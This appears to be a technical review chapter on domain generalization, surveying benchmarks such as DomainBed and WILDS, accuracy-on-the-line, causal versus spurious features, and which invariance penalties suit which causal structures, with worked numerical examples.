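*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed for domain generalization, the task of training on several environments and predicting in a new one. DomainBed began with seven datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM, Group DRO and domain-adversarial training. The datasets include two variants of MNIST, one with coloured and one with rotated digits, as well as PACS, Office-Home and the camera-trap pictures of Beery and colleagues.

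Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the models it produces. DomainBed offers three rules:

1. Hold back some data from every training environment and choose the model that is most accurate on it.
2. Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest, and choose the settings that do best on the environments left out.
3. Choose the model that is most accurate on data from the test environment. This requires labels that a developer would not normally have.

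On Colored MNIST, the selection rule can matter more than the algorithm. Under the first rule, a network that follows colour scores about 85% and one that follows shape scores at most 75%, so a good shape-based network is discarded even if IRM produces one. The second rule also selects the colour-based network, because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in whichever environment is left out. Only the third rule favours the shape-based network, because colour usually predicts the wrong label in the test environment.

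When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz implemented and tuned ERM carefully, it matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. This was surprising because many of the other algorithms had outperformed ERM in their developers' own experiments.

### Other benchmarks, similar results

The WILDS benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collects distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one of its datasets, Camelyon17, tissue images from three hospitals are used for training and images from a fourth for testing (described in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). Hospitals stain their slides and collect samples differently, and a network can learn to predict disease from those differences. Koh and colleagues found that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO mostly did no better than ERM on WILDS. One exception was CivilComments, a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, where Group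 DRO improved accuracy on the worst group.

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and reached the more positive conclusion that the field had made progress beyond ERM. Pretraining and data augmentation often helped a lot, but the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift. Pretraining and most augmentation don't force features to be independent of the environment, so their success gives little support to invariance penalties.

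*OoD-Bench* (2022) distinguishes two types of shift that earlier comparisons mixed together. In a diversity shift, the test data contain new kinds of input, such as sketches after training on photographs. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes, as it does for colour in Colored MNIST. PACS has mainly diversity shift. Methods that do well on one type often do poorly on the other, so an average over both can hide a method's strengths.

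An invariance learned in training may also fail to hold in new environments. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022) found that many algorithms made features invariant across the training environments but not in unseen ones, where less invariance was associated with larger errors. In other cases, the features became more invariant everywhere but less informative about the unseen environment, which limited accuracy.

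Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, looked for an advantage of domain generalization algorithms over ERM under label noise (wrong training labels). They show that with finite data, label noise makes ERM rely more on spurious correlations and affects domain generalization algorithms less. This robustness helped in synthetic experiments, but it did not reliably make the algorithms more accurate than ERM on real benchmarks.

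### Large pretrained models

The scores in these early comparisons are now out of date. Most of the original DomainBed experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, whereas recent methods start from networks pretrained on very large web datasets. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that this change in pretraining has raised benchmark scores dramatically, but that it is unclear whether the methods for training these networks further have improved.

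Teterwak and colleagues divided the DomainBed test images by how well the pretrained network already matched each image with its class name. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest. Much of the apparent progress in domain generalization therefore seems to depend on pretraining.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say which test data are new. If a network has already seen labelled photographs of dogs, photographs aren't an unfamiliar environment for it, even after further training on sketches. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) therefore recommends pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and using several test environments instead of one. These changes would make the comparison of algorithms cleaner, but less informative for a developer who intends to use a pretrained network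 anyway.

Even with better pretraining, invariance methods have not clearly beaten ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM). As recently as June 2026, Kostin and colleagues wrote that ERM often does better on realistic benchmarks.

### Accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A network can do better on shifted data simply because it is more accurate in general. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on data like their training data (in-distribution accuracy) with their accuracy on shifted data (out-of-distribution accuracy). When they plotted one against the other, the models fell close to a rising line on many datasets, even though their architectures and training methods differed.

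Effective robustness, a measure that Taori, Dave and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a model's height above this line. In a made-up example, suppose that ordinary models with in-distribution accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% reach 50%, 62% and 74% on the shifted data. Each point of in-distribution accuracy then goes with 1.2 points of out-of-distribution accuracy. Three new methods could compare with an ordinary model as follows:

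| Model | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Method A | 85% | 68% | 68% | 0 |
| Method B | 80% | 67% | 62% | +5 |
| Method C | 75% | 60% | 56% | +4 |

Method A gains six points on the shifted data, but an ordinary model with the same in-distribution accuracy would do equally well. Method B's five-point gain is beyond what the line predicts. Method C has positive effective robustness even though it is less accurate than the ordinary model on both kinds of data. Method A is the best choice for the shifted data, despite having no effective robustness. Effective robustness is useful for testing whether a training method changes how accuracy carries over to new data, rather than for choosing a model.

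Researchers usually fit the line after a probit transformation, which replaces an accuracy with the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Fitting the line also requires enough ordinary models over a wide range of accuracies, and Moayeri and colleagues' ObjectNet comparison had only two ordinary models.

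For some pairs of environments, models that are more accurate in one are not reliably more accurate in the other. Accuracies at two of the camera-trap locations in Terra Incognita show no clear trend, and in PACS, models with similar accuracy on sketches can differ widely in accuracy on photographs.

### Causal features on tabular data

Image benchmarks test both whether a method finds the causal features and whether those features predict well in other environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, isolated the second question by choosing the causal features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, such as age or education. The tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each has data from several environments.

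After consulting the research literature, official sources and a medical practitioner, they defined nested sets of features. The "causal" set contains only features that almost certainly influence the outcome and are unlikely to be influenced by it. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, including some that the outcome may also influence. They also identified anti-causal features in five tasks.

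In the diabetes task, the environments are racial groups. Four of the 25 features are causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal set has 17 features, including obesity and diet, which people may change after a diagnosis. Six features, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are anti-causal because diabetes makes them more likely.

For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained models using boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network and a range of robust training methods. Each method got 50 tuning trials. They chose the final models by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, then tested them in the new environment. The main experiments involved about 42,000 models.

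In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the training and the test environments, allowing for statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features were also at least as accurate in every task as those that used the smaller causal set. The size of the advantage varied. Accuracies in the new environment differed by only about one percentage point in the diabetes task, but ranged from roughly 60% to 80% in an income-prediction task.

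Nastl and Hardt found no sign that causal models lose less accuracy when the environment changes. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with only the causal ones. The causal features had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because the model always predicted the more common outcome.

The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. On their own, the anti-causal features did no better in the training environments than always giving the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

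Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, V-REx and three related algorithms that try to learn invariances, and none of these improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found a cause in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt report results for it. Another algorithm for finding causes from data listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although unemployment more plausibly affects the number of weeks worked.

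The comparison with the strict causal set is somewhat lopsided. That set has only five of the 7,491 features in the hospital-death task, and models with only causal features mostly predicted the more common outcome in seven of the 16 tasks. Their poor accuracy may reflect a lack of information. The arguably causal set is a fairer test, with 1,445 features in the hospital-death task. Models using it had a drop in accuracy indistinguishable from that of models using all features in 15 of the 16 tasks, so leaving out the remaining features neither helped nor hurt stability.

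Misclassified features are unlikely to explain the results. Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models with single features removed or added, or with random subsets of features. The only exceptions came from a task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly. Models for this task did better in the new environment without the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though that feature is almost certainly a cause of the outcome.

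One simple explanation for the success of ordinary training applies under covariate shift, where the environments differ only in how often each combination of features occurs. The best prediction for each combination is then the same in every environment, so a model close to the best predictor in one environment is also close to it in the others. Leaving out features only discards information.

Nastl and Hardt do not think their findings refute causal theory. The theory assumes that the data include all direct causes of the outcome and that the mechanism producing the outcome stays fixed. Its guarantee concerns the worst case over arbitrarily large changes to the features. In their simulations, causal features became the best choice only under strong shifts.

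### How large a shift has to be

A worked example from Kostin and colleagues lets us calculate how strong the shift must be. Y is the sum of two causes, X₁ and X₂, plus noise. Y then produces two symptoms, X₃ and X₄, each with its own noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, X₃ is higher by t for the same value of Y, while the relationship between X₄ and Y is unchanged. The causes also shift, but this doesn't matter for a model that includes both, because Y still depends on them in the same way.

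With plenty of training data, regression on all four features gives X₃ a weight of 1/3. A shift of t then moves every prediction by t/3 and adds t²/9 to the squared error. The expected errors in the new population are:

| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
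| Both causes only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using all features is best until the shift t reaches √1.5, or about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise. Using only the causes beats using all features once t exceeds √6, or about 2.4 standard deviations. If the tabular datasets contain mostly smaller shifts, this model predicts the results of Nastl and Hardt.

Invariance methods may not find the better predictor even when the shift is large. Suppose the training data come from two environments that differ only in the average of X₁. The regression on all four features is then the same in both, so IRM, V-REx and Group DRO all return the ordinary model, whose error can grow without limit. Invariant causal prediction returns only X₁, and a model based on X₁ alone also fails when X₂ shifts.

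Kostin and colleagues therefore use a few labelled examples from the new population to choose among candidate models. Their procedure first rejects candidates that do much worse than a model trained on the new examples alone. It then combines the remaining candidates and repeatedly discards those whose predictions differ too much from the combination's. In simulations of the four-feature example, four labelled examples were enough when the shift was small or large, but not when it was intermediate. Eight examples gave much lower errors for intermediate shifts.

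They also tested the procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a device with a controllable lamp, polarizing filters and sensors. The training data came from three environments with 10,000 measurements each, and the test data followed a strong intervention on another part of the device. The ordinary model had the highest error of the methods they compared. Anchor regression, a causal method for shifts of limited size, did better, and a model restricted to the variables from invariant causal prediction did better still. Their procedure reached a low error with few labelled examples. Invariance beat ordinary training on these real measurements, but they come from a physical system in which researchers deliberately changed one mechanism at a time.

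Invariances were harder to find in their second test, on the activity of ten genes in single cells. Many unobserved variables affect these genes, and invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features. The researchers had to start from all 512 possible sets, without causal knowledge to narrow them down.

### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

Defenders of invariance methods reply that most of these comparisons could not have shown a benefit. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations because they lack the kind of shift that makes reliance on spurious features harmful.

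The earlier cows and camels show how this can happen. Shape is right 80% of the time everywhere, and landscape is right 90% of the time in training. Consider a range of classifiers that follow the landscape in a share s of the pictures where the two clues conflict. Their training accuracy is 0.8 + 0.1s. If the landscape is right with probability p in the test data, their test accuracy is

0.8 + (p − 0.8)s.

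Suppose p falls from 90% in training to 85% in testing. The spurious correlation is weaker, but a classifier that always follows the landscape still gets 85% of the test pictures right, compared with 80% for one that always follows shape. Across the whole range of classifiers, test accuracy rises linearly with training accuracy. If p instead falls to 10%, the line slopes down, from 80% test accuracy for the shape classifier to 10% for the landscape classifier. Relying on landscape rather than shape lowers test accuracy only if p in testing is below 80%, the reliability of shape.

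Salaudeen and colleagues derive general conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features. They show that under these conditions, models' accuracies in the old and new environments no longer have the strong positive correlation known as accuracy on the line. A researcher can therefore screen a benchmark by training many different models and plotting their accuracies in the two environments. A strong rising line suggests that the benchmark is unsuitable for detecting reliance on spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that many image datasets in DomainBed and WILDS fail this test. Its example of a harmful shift involves a network that diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it. The network could miss patients who have not yet been treated.

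The lack of an upward trend isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good. The trend might be missing because the test set is small, or because the new environment is too unfamiliar for any of the models. It helps to know what changed between environments, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt an established correlation.

The screening test keeps this defence from being circular. It needs only a varied set of models and can be run before anyone compares invariance methods, so researchers aren't calling a benchmark misspecified just because ERM won on it. But the test also limits what the defence can establish, since ERM is still the sensible choice, whatever features it uses, for a hospital or company that will face shifts like those in the rejected benchmarks. Nastl and Hardt accept that causal methods might work on other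 data, but say proponents must provide real datasets where they do.

Even when out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy across a whole test set, the trend can reverse within parts of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used benchmarks for subsets of the test data on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the test set. Such a search can find some subsets by chance, but the examples in them also shared recognizable features. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models that improved diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

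Text benchmarks have a related problem. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared question-answering tests with direct measurements of known shortcuts. Some of the supposedly out-of-distribution datasets were worse at revealing reliance on shortcuts than an ordinary test on data like the training set. One reason is that these datasets share shortcuts with the training data, so a model that uses them keeps its high score.

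### Results when the spurious correlation reverses

On datasets where spurious features do become harmful, ordinary training can fail badly, but invariance methods don't always help much. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared methods on a version of Colored MNIST with different amounts of training data. The reference model was trained on grey images, so it could not use colour. Average test accuracy over five runs was:

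| Training images | ERM | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

IRM's lead over ERM shrank from three points to one as the dataset grew, and individual runs varied by one to two and a half points. Quadrupling the data improved ERM by 21 points, far more than switching to IRM did. According to the paper, invariance methods should do best when the spurious feature is simple and its relation to the label changes a lot, as in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds. The shifts in most DomainBed datasets are subtler and involve many features at once.

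Waterbirds penalizes models that rely on backgrounds. Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the dataset from scratch, using only the class-separating objective they analysed, and it correctly classified 10.9% of the waterbirds shown against land backgrounds. Group DRO and balanced training data help on this benchmark, but both need background labels.

The choice of training environments can matter as much as the algorithm. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms failed on Colored MNIST when the relation between colour and label was reversed only in the test environment. Adding another training environment with the usual relation left a large accuracy gap between the worst environment and the others. Adding one in which colour predicted the label correctly only 20% of the time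 made accuracy much more even across environments.

Ordinary training (ERM) can benefit from this addition without any invariance penalty. If colour predicts the label correctly 90%, 80% and 20% of the time in three equally large training environments, it is correct 63% of the time in the pooled data. Shape is correct 75% of the time, so it is now the better single predictor on the data ERM trains on.

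## Which independence fits which causal structure

Wang and Veitch offer an explanation for these mixed results that does not depend on tuning. The features a network should use satisfy different independences under different causal structures, so a method that always imposes the same independence should help on some datasets and hurt on others. In an earlier version of the work, *A Unified Causal View of Domain Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), they advise choosing the method that matches the causal structure of the data.

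### Three families of causal graphs

Their framework covers one class of distribution shifts. The spurious factor Z is unrecorded and is associated with the label because of a hidden confounder U, and environments differ only in how common each value of U is:

Pₑ(X, Y, Z) = Σᵤ P(X, Y, Z | u) Pₑ(u).

Only the last factor depends on the environment e. For example, if U is the type of farm, each type has the same mix of animals and landscapes in every region, but some regions have more farms of one type.

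Let C be the part of the input that Z doesn't influence, which is all that a counterfactually invariant predictor can use. In all three families of graphs that Wang and Veitch allow, U influences Z. They differ in how U, C and the label are connected:

- Anti-causal (U → Y → C). In the retina photographs, the disease causes the visible damage, C, and Z is the room lighting. U could be age, if older patients are more likely both to have the disease and to need the light on.
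- Confounded-outcome (U → Y ← C). In the earlier example of product reviews and their helpfulness votes, C is how well a review is argued, Z is its sentiment and U is the type of product.
- Confounded-descendant (U → C → Y). Suppose a model predicts heart attacks from a report of medical tests. Blood pressure, C, affects the risk. The layout of the report, Z, depends on the clinic and doesn't affect the risk. Income, U, could influence both a patient's blood pressure and the choice of clinic.

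The environment E acts only through U, so one can find the right independence by tracing the path from E:

| Family | Path | What C satisfies | What carries over to a new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → C | C ⊥ E, given Y | the best predictor from C, after a correction for label proportions |
| Confounded-outcome | E → U → Y ← C | C ⊥ E | nothing, without further assumptions |
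| Confounded-descendant | E → U → C → Y | Y ⊥ E, given C | the best predictor from C |

In the anti-causal family, the environment E affects C only by changing how common each label is, so it adds no information about C once the label Y is known. In the confounded-outcome family, Y is a collider between C and E, so C and E are independent unless one conditions on Y. In the confounded-descendant family, the environment adds no information about the label once C is known.

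A representation φ that uses only C automatically satisfies the first two independences. The third also requires φ to keep all the information in C that matters for the label, which a constant φ doesn't do.

### What happens under the wrong independence

The wrong independence condition on the environment can make a network use Z, just as a mismatched penalty on a labelled attribute can. Suppose the data are anti-causal and shape identifies the species perfectly. Cows make up 50% of the animals in the first environment and 80% in the second. Within each environment, the landscape is unrelated to the species, but sand appears behind 80% of the animals in the first and 50% in the second.

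Ordinary training can produce a classifier that uses only shape and makes no errors. Under a strict requirement that φ ⊥ E, a classifier that uses only shape has to give every picture the same answer, because cow shapes are more common in the second environment. Always answering "cow" is wrong for 50% of the pictures in the first environment and 20% in the second, or 35% on average. A classifier that answers "cow" only for cows on sand meets the requirement, because it gives that answer for 40% of the pictures in both environments (0.5 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.5). It is wrong for 10% of the pictures in the first environment and 40% in the second, or 25% on average. Under the requirement, the network therefore makes fewer errors if it uses the landscape.

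Invariant risk minimization (IRM) relaxes the independences, which are already weaker than counterfactual invariance, by requiring only that one classifier on φ be optimal in every environment. This is a weak version of the right condition for the confounded-descendant family. It is also valid in the anti-causal family if label proportions stay constant across environments, because C ⊥ E | Y and Y ⊥ E together make the pair (C, Y) independent of the environment, so all three independences hold. This is why rebalancing the labels made IRM work in Wang and Veitch's anti-causal version of Colored MNIST.

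### When invariance makes predictions robust

A perfectly invariant predictor is not always robust. It is robust in the confounded-descendant family, where P(Y | C) is the same in every environment. Its error rate can still rise there if difficult cases become more common, but no other predictor based on C would do better.

In the anti-causal family, P(C | Y) is the same everywhere, so P(Y | C) changes only when the label proportions change. If we can estimate the new proportions, we can correct the predictions by rescaling the odds, as with the cow-shaped animals whose odds rose from 4 to 36.

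In the confounded-outcome family, the relation between C and the label can reverse. Suppose readers of book reviews find 80% of well-argued reviews helpful and 30% of the others, while clothes shoppers prefer a quick verdict and find 40% of well-argued reviews helpful and 60% of the others. If 90% of the training reviews are about books, 76% of well-argued reviews are helpful, compared with 33% of the others. If only 10% of the new reviews are about books, the figures are 44% and 57%. A model that ignores sentiment and uses only the quality of the argument will then rank well-argued reviews above the others, even though they are less likely to be helpful.

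Veitch and colleagues rule out this reversal by assuming additive effects, so that Y = g(C) + h(U) + noise. The type of product then raises or lowers every review's score by the same amount, however well argued the review is. If the association is also purely spurious, their guarantee for anti-causal data extends to this family. The training data does not guarantee that the effects are additive.

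### Augmentation works under any of the graphs

Data augmentation can remove the need to choose between independences. Suppose a set of transformations can turn each input into every version X(z) that a different value of Z would have produced, without ever changing the correct label. Wang and Veitch show that, under any of the three graphs, training with these transformations recovers the best counterfactually invariant predictor for the training distribution if one of two further conditions holds.

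Hard consistency means that φ gives exactly the same output for an input and all its transformed versions. This is counterfactual invariance by definition, so training only has to find the most accurate predictor that satisfies it. Conditional variance regularization (CoRe) and the penalties on rotated images approximate hard consistency with a finite penalty weight.

The other condition is that the association between Z and the label is purely spurious. Ordinary training then has no reason to use Z if the transformations set Z at random, as random rotation does with the angle of a digit. The example of the word that appears only in positive reviews of comedies shows why this condition is needed. If someone rewrites every review as both a comedy review and a horror review, the word appears in the comedy version of every positive review. A network trained on both versions can use the word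 to classify the comedy versions perfectly, so its confidence will differ between two versions of the same review.

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) defines hard consistency for real changes of environment by calling a classifier f G-invariant if f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for every environment e, where G turns an input into its counterpart in environment e. Given a picture of cells, G would produce the picture another hospital would have taken of the same cells. Such a G is hard to obtain. For backgrounds, researchers can cut out the object and fill in new surroundings, but *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) notes that an earlier method of this kind needs a mask or bounding box for the object. That method also removes the object, fills the gap, and trains the network to be less confident in the original class when only the background remains.

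### Where adversarial training fits

Adversarial training can be read as augmentation with a particular set of transformations. This reading is an inference from the augmentation theorem, not a result of Wang and Veitch. The transformations are x → x + δ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the TRADES penalty with a very large weight approximates hard consistency. The theorem's requirements then become two conditions on the norm ball, the set of images within ε of the original:

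1. Every version of the picture that a different value of Z would have produced lies inside the ball.
2. No image inside the ball has a different correct label.

A perturbation budget can meet both conditions for faint sensor noise, but not for a swapped background. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, changing half of the values by 0.2 each is an ℓ2 change of about 55. Tramèr and colleagues needed a change of only 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. A ball large enough to include the new background would therefore also include pictures of other objects.

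With the usual small budget, the first condition fails and the second mostly holds, so the theorem implies nothing about how much the network relies on the background. This is consistent with the mixed experimental results and with the analysis of linear classifiers in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*.

The argument also suggests how to change adversarial training. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) replace x + δ with G(x, δ), a model of natural variation such as snow or lighting, and train against the most damaging δ. When no formula for the variation exists, they train an image generator on unlabelled pictures to produce it. On parts of ImageNet-C, including snow and changes in brightness, their networks were up to 30 percentage points more accurate than the baselines. The worst-case search now covers changes likely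 to occur in use, but developers have to know which kind of change to expect and have pictures of it.

### Several spurious attributes at once

Real datasets often differ in more than one spurious attribute. Satellite images, for instance, vary with both the year and the region. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study this case with a graph in which C causes the label. They distinguish four relations between an attribute A and the label:

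- Independent, like the angle of a digit that people write at any angle. Both C ⊥ A and C ⊥ A | Y hold.
- Causal, where the label determines the attribute, as when researchers colour a digit according to its label. Only C ⊥ A | Y holds, because the colour carries information about the label and so about the shape.
- Confounded, where a hidden variable influences both. Only C ⊥ A holds.
- Selected, where the association comes from how people chose the sample. Only C ⊥ A | Y holds.

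No single independence appears in all four cases. Kaur and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that enforces one fixed independence, there is a dataset on which it can't produce the best predictor whose loss stays the same across shifts. This is true even with one attribute. With several attributes, a single penalty can be right for one and wrong for another in the same dataset.

Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule for labelled attributes. A counterfactually invariant predictor satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | S for every valid adjustment set S, meaning a set of variables that blocks every non-causal path from Z to the prediction but no causal ones. S is the label in the anti-causal family and can be empty in the confounded-outcome family. In the confounded-descendant family, the path Z ← U → C stays open whether or not one conditions on the label, so neither of Veitch and colleagues' two penalties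 is correct.

Kaur and colleagues' method, CACM, asks the user which of the four relations each attribute has and adds a separate penalty for each attribute. They tested it on MNIST digits with two classes, varying the colour, the angle or both. Accuracy in the unseen environment was:

| Method | Independence | Colour | Angle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| MMD | φ ⊥ E | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
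| Conditional MMD | φ ⊥ E, given Y | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| IRM | Y ⊥ E, given φ | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | depends on the attribute | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When both attributes shifted, every existing method tested did worse than guessing. CACM's lead may be partly because it receives the colour of each training image, while the other methods receive only the environment. All the methods used validation data that followed the test distribution.

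In a second experiment, Kaur and colleagues avoided the difference in information by using the same lighting labels for all four penalties they compared. They used small NORB, a collection of photographed toys, with training data in which the label determined the lighting. Accuracy was 72.7% with C ⊥ A, 76.2% with C ⊥ A | E, 79.7% with C ⊥ A | Y and 85.4% with C ⊥ A | Y, E. The last penalty is correct because the environments contain different toys, so C varies between them. All four beat ERM (65.5%), so even the incorrect penalties helped here, but accuracy fell below 40% when an incorrect penalty was given a large weight.

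### The methods compared

Kaur and colleagues group the common methods by the independence each one targets. The table combines this grouping with Wang and Veitch's families and adds the methods that use other information.

| Method | Information needed | Condition imposed | Structure in which it is right | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | labels only | nearly constant output within the budget | any family, if the ball contains all spurious changes and no change of label | large cues such as backgrounds remain |
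| Augmentation with a consistency penalty | transformations that change Z but not the label | same output for all versions | any family | transformations miss the real shift or change the label |
| CoRe | several images of the same object | same output within each group | derived for anti-causal data; needs Z to vary within groups | Z is constant within groups |
| Domain-adversarial training, MMD, CORAL | environment labels | φ ⊥ E (for CORAL, equal covariances only) | confounded-outcome | loss of core features when label proportions change |
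| Class-conditional alignment | environment labels and class labels | φ ⊥ E, given Y | anti-causal | loss of features that cause the label |
| IRM, V-REx | environment labels, many varied environments | same best classifier, or same loss, in every environment | confounded-descendant; anti-causal with constant label proportions | too few environments; for V-REx, unequal noise |
| Penalty on a labelled attribute | labels for Z | f ⊥ Z, or f ⊥ Z given Y | confounded-outcome for the first, anti-causal for the second | the wrong choice increases reliance on Z |
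| Group DRO, balanced groups | labels for Z | no independence; low loss in every group | any family, if new data contain the same groups | unlabelled attributes, very small groups |

### Unknown graphs and shifts without an invariant part

To use the table, a developer has to know the causal graph, which can rarely be inferred from the data. Kaur and colleagues show that an independent attribute can be detected from data, but that distinguishing the other three relations generally requires outside knowledge, which they argue is easier to obtain than a full graph. For instance, a hospital may know that its staining method has nothing to do with which patients are ill.

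Behnam and Wang try to infer the causal structure automatically. Their method, SaCRL, measures how strongly the representation violates each of the three independences and gives the least violated one the most weight in the penalty. The idea is that a network can satisfy the right independence and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. On five benchmarks built from published causal graphs, SaCRL chose the correct family in 75% to 95% of runs.

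The results on images are less convincing. On Colored MNIST, SaCRL reached 45.2% in the reversed environment, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. Behnam and Wang argue that IRM scored low because it imposes the wrong independence. However, the labels in this dataset are balanced, so shape satisfies all three independences. CIRCE, a method that imposes the independence they consider correct, scored only 10.3%. On PACS, SaCRL chose the confounded-descendant family when photographs or cartoons were the unseen style and the anti-causal family for paintings or sketches, although leaving out one style shouldn't change whether objects cause pictures. Statistical tests rejected all three independences on every split, so the chosen family was only the closest fit. SaCRL still had the highest average accuracy on PACS, at 64.3% against 62.2% for ERM, but Behnam and Wang chose the penalty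 weight using accuracy in the test environment.

The rejections on PACS raise the possibility that no feature is invariant. In each of Wang and Veitch's families, the confounder acts directly on the label or on C, but never on both. If it acts on both, C generally satisfies none of the three independences. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue in *When Shift Happens* (2025) that this is normal in tabular data. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

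They estimated four kinds of shift in eight datasets, using mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. All the estimates were above zero, including those for P(X | Y) and P(Y | X). The estimates for P(Y | X) can't be right as they stand, however. Seven of the eight are about 2, but the mutual information between a yes-or-no outcome and anything else is at most 1 bit. The chain rule gives a check:

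I(Y; E | X) = I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(X; E).

Putting their other three estimates into this formula gives values between 0.02 and 0.42. These are still positive, which supports their conclusion, but the smallest could easily be estimation error.

If neither P(X | Y) nor P(Y | X) is stable, a single invariant predictor may be the wrong goal. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, Y rises with X within every environment, but a hidden confounder makes the pooled data slope downwards. Ordinary regression learned the wrong slope, and IRM, V-REx and Group DRO behaved similarly. Adding summary statistics of each environment, such as its average X, restored the correct slope because these statistics contain information about the confounder. Adding a variable influenced by the confounder further improved predictions in new environments. Both additions give the model information about the environment,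 which domain-adversarial training would try to remove.
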